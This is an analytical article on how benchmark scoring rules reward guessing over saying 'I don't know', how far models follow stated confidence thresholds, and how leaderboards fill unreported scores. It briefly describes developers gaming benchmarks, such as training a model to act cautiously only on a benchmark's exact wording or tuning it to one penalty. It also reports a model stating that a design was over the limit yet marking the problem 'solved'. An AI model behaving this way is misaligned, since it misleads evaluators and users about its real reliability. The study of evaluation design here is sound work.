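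Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where an AI grader scores replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an invented answer. The sample was small, but it included some of the benchmarks that developers quoted most often in 2025, such as GPQA and SWE-bench.

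One of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. This doesn't solve the problem, because a model that got every question wrong with 0% stated confidence would get a perfect score of zero.

AI graders sometimes accept wrong answers, which can make guessing even more attractive. Suppose a grader accepts one wrong answer in ten and deducts 1 point for each one it catches. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct then earns $p + 0.1(1-p) - 0.9(1-p)$ points on average, and the threshold for answering falls from 50% to about 44%.

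OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives a real pair of results that resembles the invented one. They come from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although for every 100 questions it gives only two more right answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini and 49 more wrong ones. The order reverses once $L$, the deduction for a wrong answer, exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04. gpt-5-thinking-mini is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good. With a deduction of 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 and o4-mini scores −51, both below the 0 that a model would score by declining every question.

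The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues shows how scoring by accuracy can penalize a method that reduces hallucination. In their experiment on SimpleQA, a model answers each question twice and declines if it judges that its two answers disagree. The questions didn't mention any scoring rule. The scores below are out of 100.

| Model | Accuracy without and with the check | Score at $L$ = 1 without and with the check | Deduction above which the check pays |
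|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | about 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | about 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | about 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | about 0.30 |

The last column is the number of right answers lost divided by the number of wrong answers avoided. GPT-5, for example, lost 7 right answers per 100 questions and avoided 30 wrong ones, so the check raises its score if each wrong answer is penalized by more than 7/30 of a point. The check lowers accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would always reject it. A deduction of a little over half a point would make it worthwhile for all of them.

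Most benchmarks still grade answers as right or wrong. Of the nine evaluations in version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, from November 2026, AA-Omniscience is the only one whose published scoring gives credit for declining. Some other evaluations penalize particular mistakes. AutomationBench-AA gives a task zero if the model breaks something it should have left alone, and Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test outside the index, gives zero for any material hallucination. But a model that does nothing in these tests also gets zero, so holding back when unsure can't raise its score.

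### Stating the threshold in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question. For example, a question could include the instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The 2025 paper gives the deduction for 75% as 2, but its formula and the 2026 version both give 3.) With a threshold of zero, the model should make its best guess, as in an ordinary exam.

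One reason to state the scoring rule is fairness. If a benchmark leaves it out, a cautious model and a bold one can each behave reasonably, and the ranking depends on which one happens to match the unstated rule. When the benchmark states a confidence threshold, the best policy is always to answer only if the chance of being right is above that threshold, so one model can lead at every threshold. The grading is still objective even if the threshold is somewhat arbitrary or random.

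The researchers also want this wording added to existing benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, rather than to more hallucination tests. A model that learns to decline might gain on one specialist test and lose on nine popular ones. The method works only if models act on the stated penalty. The 2026 paper also concedes that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so models may behave differently in everyday use. Scoring every reply as right, wrong or declined is also crude, because a reply such as "I'm not sure, but I would guess 1912" doesn't fit well into any of the three.

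### Rules with a moving threshold

A fixed penalty sets the same threshold for every model. Several popular measures have no explicit penalty, and their thresholds depend on how well the model has done so far. In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of questions, $c$ the number right, $m$ the number attempted and $u$ the number declined.

**Accuracy on attempted items** is $c/m$. One more attempt, with a chance $p$ of being right, changes it on average to $(c+p)/(m+1)$, which is higher only if $p$ is above $c/m$. Model A is right on 60 of 80 attempts, so it should answer another question only if it is more than 75% sure. Dropping its weakest answers raises a model's accuracy and therefore this threshold, so some of the remaining answers become worth dropping too. The best strategy is to answer the single question it is surest of and decline the other 99. A tester who uses this measure therefore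 has to require a minimum number of attempts.

**The c@1 measure**, which Anselmo Peñas and Álvaro Rodrigo proposed in 2011 for question-answering systems, credits each declined question at the model's own accuracy over the whole test:

$$\text{c@1} = \frac{1}{n}\left(c + u\,\frac{c}{n}\right) = \frac{c\,(n+u)}{n^2}$$

Model A gets its 60 points plus 20 × 0.6 = 12 for the questions it declined, for a total of 72. Model B declines nothing and stays at 66. A model that declines everything has an accuracy of zero, so it gets no points for declining.

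Attempting one of the declined questions changes the top of the fraction from $c(n+u)$ to an average of $(c+p)(n+u-1)$. The second is larger when

$$p > \frac{c}{n+u-1}$$

For model A the threshold is 60/119, or about 50.4%. This is lower than the 60% credit a blank earns because a right answer also raises the credit for the remaining blanks.

A weak model has a much lower threshold for answering. With 10 right answers and 50 blanks, it should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 10/149, or about 7%. So c@1 encourages weaker models to guess more, which is hard to justify if a wrong answer does the same harm whichever model gives it.

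**The F-score**, which SimpleQA uses, combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones. It takes their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two, which works out as

$$F = \frac{2c}{n+m}$$

One more attempt changes the F-score on average to $2(c+p)/(n+m+1)$, which is an improvement when $p$ is above $c/(n+m)$, or half the current F-score. Since the F-score can't exceed 1, this threshold can't exceed 50%, and for most models it is much lower. For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted 48% of the questions and got 22% of all questions right, so its F-score is about 0.30, and any answer with more than a 15% chance of being right would raise it on average.

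The following table applies these rules, in order of threshold, to the two invented models. The last column gives the chance of being right that A must exceed to gain by answering one more question.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Ahead | A's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60 | 66 | B | 0% |
| Deduct 0.25 | 55 | 57.5 | B | 20% |
| F-score | 66.7 | 66 | A | 33.3% |
| Deduct 1 | 40 | 32 | A | 50% |
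| Half a point for declining | 70 | 66 | A | 50% |
| c@1 | 72 | 66 | A | 50.4% |
| Accuracy on attempted items | 75 | 66 | A | 75% |
| Deduct 3 | 0 | −36 | A | 75% |

B's extra answers have a 30% chance of being right, so B leads under the rule with a 20% threshold and A leads under the rule with a 33.3% threshold. With a deduction of 3, A only ties with a model that declines everything, even though three-quarters of A's answers are right. If A had been told about that deduction, it could have beaten that model by declining the questions it was least likely to get right.

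### AA-Omniscience and the Artificial Analysis index

AA-Omniscience, the factual test from Artificial Analysis, has two scoring systems, one of which is a net score that uses a fixed-penalty rule with $L$ = 1. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) define the net score in *AA-Omniscience* as right answers minus wrong answers, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. Partly right answers and declined questions count as zero. The prompt tells models that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it doesn't give the deduction or the 50% confidence threshold. This leaves unclear how cautious models should be, a problem Kalai and colleagues want to remove.

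At launch, the net score ranked models differently from accuracy. GPT-5 at its high setting tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but gave so many wrong answers that its net score was about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku was right 16% of the time but scored higher, about −6, because it declined much more often. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have placed fourth.

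A model that declined every question would score zero and rank above any model with a negative score. This is an acknowledged limitation, but the ranking is defensible. For someone who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, a model with a negative score is worse than no model at all. The ranking would still be odd on a leaderboard meant to measure knowledge. None of the tested models came close to declining everything. The most cautious attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

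The overall Artificial Analysis index doesn't use the net score. In version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight, made up of 10% for accuracy and 5% for the "non-hallucination rate", which is 1 minus the hallucination rate. The name could suggest the share of a model's answers that are wrong, but Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

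The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't right, including declined questions. Model A has 40 such responses, 20 of them wrong answers, so its rate is 50%, even though only a quarter of its attempts were wrong. Model B never declines, so its rate is 100%. Out of the 15 index points, A gets 6 for accuracy and 2.5 for not hallucinating, or 8.5 in total. B gets 6.6 for accuracy and 0 for not hallucinating.

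A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero and earns 5 of the 15 points. A model that answers every question, with no partly right answers, earns only its accuracy points, so it has to be right more than half the time to score higher. A low hallucination rate isn't evidence of knowledge. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%.

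The threshold for this pair of measures moves too. Let $r$ be the share of questions that a model gets right, $w$ the share it gets wrong and $q = 1 - r$ the share it doesn't get right. The model's points are

$$10r + 5\left(1 - \frac{w}{q}\right)$$

Attempting a declined question can raise the hallucination rate in two ways. A wrong answer adds to the top of the fraction, and a right answer takes one away from the bottom. On a long test, weighing both effects against the gain in accuracy gives the condition for answering:

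$$p\,(2q^2 + q - w) > q$$

For a model that has declined everything so far, $q$ is 1 and $w$ is 0, so it should answer when it is more than one-third confident. For a model that gets 50% of questions right and 25% wrong, the threshold is 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds.

For a very good model, the threshold can pass 100%, so that even an answer certain to be right would lower its points. This happens when $w$ is greater than $2q^2$, as is already the case for the leading model. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. This means that, of the test's 3,000 questions, it gets about 2,370 right and 360 (12%) wrong, and the other 270 (9%) are partly right or declined. Its hallucination rate is 360/630, or 57%, and it earns about 10.04 points under the version 5.0.1 weights. If it correctly answered 30 of the questions it had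 declined, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise to 360/600, or 60%, and its total would fall to 10.00.

The loss is tiny, but a ranking shouldn't penalize a model for answering more questions correctly. A few errors can also have a very large effect near the top. A model with 99% right and 1% wrong would score 9.9 points, while one with 98% right that declined the rest would score 14.8.

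Both problems come from leaving right answers out of the denominator. Dividing the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions would fix both. The points would then be $10r + 5(1-w)$, which is a fixed-penalty rule with $L$ = 0.5 plus 5 points that every model gets. The threshold would be one-third for all models, and a right answer would always help.

### Who should set the penalty

In principle, $L$ is the harm a wrong answer does divided by the good a right one does, both measured against getting no answer. Suppose a right answer saves a lawyer 5 minutes of searching, and a wrong one takes 45 minutes to discover and undo. The deduction should be 9, and the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. A novelist looking for ideas might gain 5 minutes from a good suggestion and lose 1 minute on a bad one. That makes $L$ 0.2 and the threshold about 17%, so no single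 leaderboard setting suits both users.

Kalai and colleagues also point out that some errors do more harm than others. Inventing an expansion of an acronym usually does less damage than giving a false figure for how many people a lift can carry. The direction of an error can matter too, since overstating the lift's capacity is worse than understating it. They note that OpenAI's guidance for its models only ranks the outcomes, with a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking requires some deduction for a wrong answer but doesn't specify how much.

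A model's developer is a poor choice to set the deduction, because a higher deduction favors more cautious models and the developer would gain by choosing one that suits their own. Benchmark designers know more about how much harm errors do in their subject, and a medical test could reasonably have a higher deduction than a trivia quiz. Whoever sets the deduction should do so before seeing any results.

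High deductions also require a more reliable test. With $L$ = 9, changing one answer from wrong to right moves the score on a 100-question test by 10 points, so luck affects the score more. Mistakes in the answer key also have a larger effect. If 5 of the 100 keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 95 with no deduction and 95 − 45 = 50 with a deduction of 9. Benchmarks with as many faulty items as the audits in the previous section found aren't reliable enough for a 90% threshold.

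For a general leaderboard, a deduction of 1 is a reasonable default, as long as the prompt states it. The operator should also publish the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, so that readers can apply their own deduction. The recalculated scores would still reflect what each model did under the original rule, and a model might have declined more often under a harsher one. Testing at several stated deductions would give better figures, but each would need a separate run. Even from a single run, the operator could publish the deduction at which neighbouring models swap places. For models A and B it is 0.43, so B is the better choice only for people whose loss from a wrong answer is less than 43% of their gain from a right one.

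## Whether models act on the stated penalty

A stated penalty gives every model the same rule, but models differ in how well they follow it, so the score mixes knowledge, calibration and obedience. Knowledge is how many items a model gets right when it has to answer them all. Calibration is how well its confidence matches its success rate. About 80% of the answers it calls 80% sure should be right. Obedience is how consistently it answers when its confidence meets the stated threshold and abstains when it doesn't.

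Suppose three models take a test of 100 questions. Each has a 96% chance of being right on each of 50 easy questions and a 20% chance on each of 50 hard ones, so each would get 58 right on average if it answered everything. Model C is calibrated and acts on the stated penalty. Model D also acts on the penalty but is overconfident, reporting 80% confidence in its answers to the hard questions. Model E is calibrated but answers every question regardless of the penalty.

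| Deduction (threshold) | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (75%) | 42 | −68 | −68 |
| 9 (90%) | 30 | 30 | −320 |

At a deduction of 3, D and E get the same score for different reasons. D needs better estimates of its own confidence, while E only needs software that withholds any answer whose confidence is below the threshold. To tell them apart, a tester can force the model to answer every question, ask how confident it is in each answer, and then let it decline under several stated thresholds.

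Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured each model's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with the option of not answering. From the two rounds they estimated each model's implicit threshold, the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or decline. They also tried stating a threshold to the models. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that large models declined more as that threshold rose but did not follow it closely, and that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of only 10%.

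### Raising the penalty

When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule to four frontier models on SimpleQA, the models declined more often as the threshold rose. However, at deductions of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, but a negative score alone can't distinguish overconfidence from failure to follow the stated rule, as Models D and E show.

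*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured models' stated confidence and how often they declined to answer, using stated deductions from 0 to 100 on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and a set of school mathematics problems. Stated confidence stayed flat as the deduction grew, as it should, because a penalty doesn't change the chance of being right. But the share of questions the models declined also stayed nearly flat. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

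The researchers then ignored the models' own decisions and applied the threshold to their stated confidence. These are some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over deductions of 10 or more and scaled for the size of the deduction. A model that declined every question would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied for it |
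|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The gain from the third column to the fourth measures the loss from not acting on the penalty, and any remaining loss comes from overconfidence. Failure to act on the penalty explains nearly all of GPT-5-nano's loss but less than half of Gemini-2.5-Flash's. GPT-5-nano's final score is not impressive, however, because the model probably declines almost every question. Its average confidence is 51%, and a deduction of 10 requires 91% confidence to justify answering.

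Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, rewarded declining as well as penalizing errors. GPT-5 mini could answer or say "I don't know" to questions from PopQA, a factual test with many obscure subjects. Whenever it declined, the researchers then made it guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one. If a right answer earns $a$, a wrong one loses $b$ and declining earns $g$, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above

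$$\frac{b+g}{a+b}$$

Changing one payoff at a time should have moved this threshold a long way:

| Payoffs (right, wrong, declining) | Threshold | Wrong share of answers given | Share of right answers not withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +0.4 | 70% | 41.8% | 90.0% |
| +100, −1, +0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% | 94.2% |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% | 90.6% |
| +1, −1, +40 | never answer | 28.5% | 67.7% |

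Multiplying the deduction by 100 had almost no effect. Multiplying the reward for declining by 100 made GPT-5 mini more cautious, but not nearly enough. The model still answered two-thirds of the questions it could get right, even though declining earned 40 times as much as a right answer.

### Wording matters more than the number

Moon's experiments suggest that small open models respond to how a prompt mentions declining, but hardly at all to the stated threshold. Moon tested twelve versions of four models, using the wording that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. At a stated threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased the share declined, but the share fell by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points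 without it.

Decisions on individual questions give a stricter test. A model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at any higher threshold, as long as its confidence in the answer stays the same. On average, the models were inconsistent in this way on 13.5% of questions, and the worst model was inconsistent on 40%.

Poor calibration could explain some bad decisions, so Moon also ran a test that didn't require models to be calibrated. The prompt showed a model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following it exactly, the average was 0.037. This is fairly direct evidence of models not following the threshold, although some seemed to weigh their own estimate of the answer alongside the stated probability. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B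 and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to decide without being given the probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of questions they declined by only about 3 points.

The share of questions declined ranged from 9% to 35% across different wordings of the same 75% threshold. It was 55% when the prompt gave no threshold and told the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know. Zong and colleagues found that the effect of such an instruction also varies widely between models. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of questions, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 70%, and Llama 3 8B 0.2%. Rewriting one sentence of the prompt could therefore change the order of models on a leaderboard.

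The share of replies counted as declined can also depend on the grader. For one of Moon's models, an AI grader counted 20% of replies as declined, while a program that looked for phrases such as "not sure" in the first sentence counted 1%.

Moon's largest models had 32 billion parameters, while the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded to the threshold. The flat results from Wang and colleagues include commercial models, but mostly smaller and cheaper ones. The strongest models may now follow a stated threshold better, but none of these studies tested the models that led the rankings in late 2026.

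### Training models to follow the threshold

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried to teach the rule to Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the replies that earn more reward. The training prompts stated thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, and the tests used 65% and 85%, so memorizing how cautious to be at each training threshold wouldn't have been enough. With a threshold $t$, a right answer earned $1-t$, a wrong one lost $t$ and declining earned 0, which is the fixed-penalty rule rescaled.

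Training on all three thresholds reduced the share of trivia questions the model answered from 79.4% to 27.6%, and the error rate among those answers from 42.9% to 22.1%. But raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share answered by only 2.0 percentage points. The reduction was 2.2 points in a control version, where the prompts stated varying thresholds but the reward always used 75%. Training therefore made the model more cautious overall but did not noticeably improve how well it followed the stated threshold.

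This kind of training may be part of the difficulty. For each question the model produces eight replies, and each reply's reward counts only relative to the average of the others. If the model answers in all eight, the rule subtracts the same $t$ from every reward, so the threshold cancels out. The model can therefore learn about the threshold only from questions that it answers in some replies and declines in others. Terven and colleagues point out this problem but don't claim that it explains their results.

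They had more success with a separate program that estimates whether each answer is right and withholds it if the estimate is below the threshold. It released about 41% of answers at a 65% threshold and 21% at an 85% threshold, with an overall error rate of 14.5%. Such a filter always applies the threshold, but its results still depend on how well its estimates are calibrated. On a second set of questions, without recalibration, it scored slightly worse than declining every question would have. Moon found a similar problem when a filter calibrated on trivia questions was used on answers to PopQA.

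Moon's own attempt at training shows that learned caution can be fragile. A model trained at thresholds of 50% and 90% answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1%, but when Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%. Training at four thresholds made the model answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same instruction still undid its caution.

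Moon also cites earlier work by Mohamadi and colleagues, in which one model trained on several penalties responded weakly to them. Models each trained for a single penalty did well, and at high penalties they beat an outside filter. Adapting a model to one known penalty seems to be easier than training it to respond to any stated penalty.

### Telling models the rule or applying it afterwards

A tester can also leave the penalty out of the prompt and apply it only when scoring the answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) used this method on three commercial products that search a customer's documents and answer from what they find. Each product answered 1,000 questions three times, and the researchers deducted 4 points per error without telling the providers.

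| Product | Right | Declined | Score with 1 deducted | 4 deducted | 9 deducted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

Gemini was right most often but came second at deductions of 1 and 4, and third at 9. This was partly because the researchers counted any reply to 18 questions as an error, even a correct one, since the documents didn't contain the answers. Gemini replied in 53 of the 54 trials of these questions and was factually right in 33. If correct answers to these questions had counted as right for every product, Gemini would have led at a deduction of 1 and stayed ahead of CustomGPT.ai at 9, by about 0.70 to 0.67.

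The special rule makes sense for products that are supposed to answer only from documents, but it measures whether they keep to their sources, not how well they predict their own errors. CustomGPT.ai employs do Rosario and colleagues, who disclose that only the other two products received an instruction to decline when the documents lacked an answer. Those two products' willingness to answer therefore partly reflects the researchers' prompt.

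Kalai and colleagues scored the same four models with a deduction of 1, both with and without stating the rule, so their experiment allows a direct comparison of the two designs. Scores are out of 100.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 |

Stating the rule helped every model and reversed the order of the bottom three. Both orders are valid, since they measure different things. Leaving the rule unstated tests a model's usual caution, which is what most users encounter. Stating it also tests whether the model can adjust that caution, which matters to a business that plans to set its own threshold.

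A stated penalty is harder to game than an unstated one that developers know about, because the model has to respond to the stated penalty, while an unstated one only requires developers to choose a general level of caution. That general level also affects customers, so a developer who makes a model too cautious may lose business. With a stated penalty, a developer could train the model to be cautious when it sees the benchmark's exact sentence and leave its everyday behaviour unchanged. Testers can make this harder by varying the wording.

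### Penalties and impossible problems

When a question has no valid answer, the best reply is to say so. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave models problems about loaded steel beams and spinning disks. In about half of the problems, the load was more than the beam could carry or the speed would burst the disk. One version of the prompt gave 1 point for a correct answer, -9 for a wrong one and 0 for "cannot solve".

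The prompt made some models much better at rejecting impossible disks. Claude Opus 4.8 went from rejecting 5 of 18 to all 18, and Claude Opus 5 from 9 to 18, and neither rejected a valid disk. But Claude Haiku 5.5 also rejected 16 of 20 valid beams. The scoring barely discourages this, because a model that rejects a valid problem loses only the point it might have earned. It loses at most 16 points for 16 such mistakes, but 18 points for accepting two impossible designs.

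The rule also gives no credit for discovering that a problem is impossible. A model that proves a beam would collapse gets 0, the same as one that finds the calculation too hard. In a separate experiment, Yang and Wang asked only whether each design was feasible. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the 40 valid ones. When asked for a full answer and told to decline if any requested quantity had no valid value, it accepted 21 of the same 40 impossible designs. In 10 of those replies, it stated that the design was over the limit but still marked the problem "solved".

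A better rule would treat "impossible" as an answer, worth 1 point when correct and −9 when wrong, and keep 0 for "cannot solve".

### Tuning a model to one penalty

A developer can adjust a model's willingness to answer with further training, a standing instruction or an outside filter. Suppose model F takes a 100-question test. It has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of the questions, a 70% chance on another 30 and a 30% chance on the last 30. Its developer can let it answer all 100, only the 70 it is most likely to get right, or only the 40 it is most likely to get right. Model G knows more, but it always answers and gets 72 of the 100 right.

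| Model and setting | Wrong share of answers | No deduction | Deduct 1 | Deduct 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, answers 100 | 32% | 68 | 36 | −60 |
| F, answers 70 | 16% | 59 | 48 | 15 |
| F, answers 40 | 5% | 38 | 36 | 30 |
| G, answers 100 | 28% | 72 | 44 | −40 |

On a leaderboard that deducts 1 point, F's developer can beat G by choosing the middle setting. Publishing scores at several deductions, as Do Rosario and colleagues did, would reveal that choice. However, scores recalculated from one run can't show whether a model acts on the stated penalty. Testing that requires a separate run for each stated threshold.

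If the leaderboard still needs one number, it can average the results over many thresholds. The scale that Terven and colleagues used suits this because it stops the largest deductions from dominating the average. Over all thresholds from 0 to 100%, F averages 18 points when it answers everything, 24 at the middle setting and 18 at the cautious one. If F followed each stated threshold, it would average 26.75, more than at any fixed setting. But G averages only 22, so a tuned F would still rank above G, the more knowledgeable model.

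Averaging over thresholds is closely related to scoring confidence directly. If a model has confidence $q$ in an answer and gives it whenever the threshold is below $q$, its average over all thresholds is

$$q - \frac{q^2}{2} \ \text{ if right}, \qquad -\frac{q^2}{2} \ \text{ if wrong}$$

This is a rescaled version of the Brier score, a standard measure based on the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. A model does best on average by reporting its true chance of being right. If a model acts on the stated penalty, a tester could skip the separate runs and ask for an answer and a confidence on every question. For other models, the difference between the results of the two methods shows how much the score drops because the model doesn't act on the penalty.

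The tester can also use the same answers and confidences to plot error rate against the share of questions answered. To do this, the tester sorts a model's answers from most to least confident and calculates the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. At 100%, the curve shows knowledge alone, with G getting 28% wrong and F 32%. At smaller shares, it shows how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. When Zong and colleagues plotted GPT-5 mini's results under all the payoffs and instructions they tried, the points lay close to a single curve. The prompts had mostly changed how many questions the model answered, so comparing two models at different points on their curves would reveal little about which was better.

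A curve also depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model that adds 20 points to every estimate keeps the same curve. Nor does the curve show how many questions the model will answer in ordinary use. A leaderboard could publish the curve for the full benchmark and use a smaller sample to test whether models act on the stated threshold, with three or more thresholds and several wordings. Moon needed only 500 questions to show that the threshold made almost no difference.

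## Filling in unreported benchmark scores

A model that declines a question was at least given the question, but when a benchmark score is unreported, the developer may never have run the test. Anyone who wants one overall score per model must either fill in the missing scores or use a ranking method that can handle gaps. Statisticians use the term *imputation* for filling a gap with an estimate.

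Suppose a leaderboard gives equal weight to four benchmarks, and Model B is two points worse than Model A on each. A's developer reports every result, but B's developer leaves out the last two, where B would score 58 and 48.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Model B | 88 | 78 | unreported (58) | unreported (48) | 68 |
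| Median of other models | | | 55 | 45 | |

Six common rules give B very different totals:

| Rule | What goes in B's gaps | B's total | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renormalised average | nothing | 83 | B |
| Zeros | 0 and 0 | 41.5 | A |
| Medians | 55 and 45 | 66.5 | A |
| Half median, half B's own mean | 69 and 64 | 74.75 | B |
| Shared benchmarks only | nothing | 83, against 85 for A | A |
| Model effect plus benchmark effect | 58 and 48 | 68 | A |

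### Averages, zeros and medians

The renormalised average implicitly fills both of B's gaps with 83, B's mean on the other two benchmarks. That is a very generous guess for a benchmark where the median model scores 45.

Counting gaps as zeros makes B look 28.5 points worse than A instead of 2 points worse. A zero can be fair for a blocked item, but for an unreported benchmark it assumes that B would fail every question. Public tables are mostly empty, so with this method a model's total would depend mainly on how many results it had.

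Medians work well for B because B is close to the median model. They work badly for models that are much better or worse, because every model missing a benchmark gets the same score for it. Suppose a weak model reports 60 and 50 and would score 30 and 20 on the other two benchmarks. Medians raise its average from 40 to 52.5. A very strong model that reports 98 and 96 and would score 90 and 88 drops from 93 to 73.5. The medians can also be wrong, since they come from published scores. If only strong models have published results on a hard benchmark, its median will be too high for everyone else.

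### Blending the median with the model's own mean

A blend looks like a sensible compromise, because it takes account of both the benchmark's difficulty and the model's strength. If the median gets a share $w$ of the weight and B's own mean gets the rest, B's total is

$$83 - 16.5w$$

Weighting B's own mean and the median equally gives B 74.75, still well ahead of A. A moves ahead only when the median gets more than about 79% of the weight, and B gets its true total of 68 when the median gets about 91%. B's own mean comes from the two easy benchmarks, so any weight on it inflates B's filled-in scores on the hard ones.

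BenchLM, a website that ranks language models, switched from a renormalised average to an even blend in July 2026, after an inversion in its ranking of the Qwen3.7 models. The new rule changed 170 of the site's 272 scores, or 62.5%. Ten days later, BenchLM replaced the blend too. Anyone comparing a BenchLM score from June with one from after the second change would have to work out how much of the difference came from the change in rules.

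### Using only the results that models share

Comparing models only on the benchmarks they share requires no estimated scores. A beats B 85 to 83 on the two shared benchmarks, and this two-point gap happens to match the gap on the full set.

The method can give inconsistent results with more than two models, because different pairs share different benchmarks. Suppose X beats Y by 70 to 65 on one benchmark, Y beats Z by 60 to 55 on a second, and Z beats X by 60 to 50 on a third. If these are the only results, no ranking of the three models agrees with every comparison.

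Using only benchmarks with a score for every model avoids such circles but leaves little data for the ranking. Of the 84 models in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's filtered table, at most 42 had scores on the same four benchmarks, and at most 11 had scores on the same seven.

A two-way fit uses all the results at once. It assumes that each score is the sum of a model effect, for how good the model is, and a benchmark effect, for how easy the benchmark is. It then finds the effects whose sums are closest to the known scores, usually by minimizing the sum of squared errors. With only A and B in the table, the shared benchmarks put B's effect two points below A's, so the fit fills in B's missing scores as 58 and 48, where A scored 60 and 50. For X, Y and Z, the fitted effects are a compromise that puts Z first, about 1.7 points ahead of Y and 3.3 ahead of X.

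The fit gets B exactly right because the example gives B the same deficit on every benchmark. Real models have strengths and weaknesses, and the gaps between them shrink near the top of the scale. If a model is 10 points better than average on a hard benchmark, a two-way fit predicts that it will score 105 on one where the average is 95. Item response theory, the subject of the next section, replaces the sum with a curve that can't go above 100%.

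### Completing rankings instead of scores

Adding scores also assumes that a point means the same thing on every benchmark. This is a problem when one benchmark reports a percentage and another reports a speed or an Elo rating. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2024) therefore fills gaps in rankings rather than in scores.

One method takes each benchmark's ranking of the models that have results and considers every way of inserting the others without changing the known order. If A beats B and C is untested, then C could come first, between A and B, or last. The method treats these possibilities as equally likely and averages over them. It then combines the benchmarks with a Borda count, a voting method that adds up each candidate's places in all the rankings.

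The average has a simple form. If $k$ of $N$ models have results on a benchmark, the model in place $r$ among them gets an average place of

$$\frac{r(N+1)}{k+1}$$

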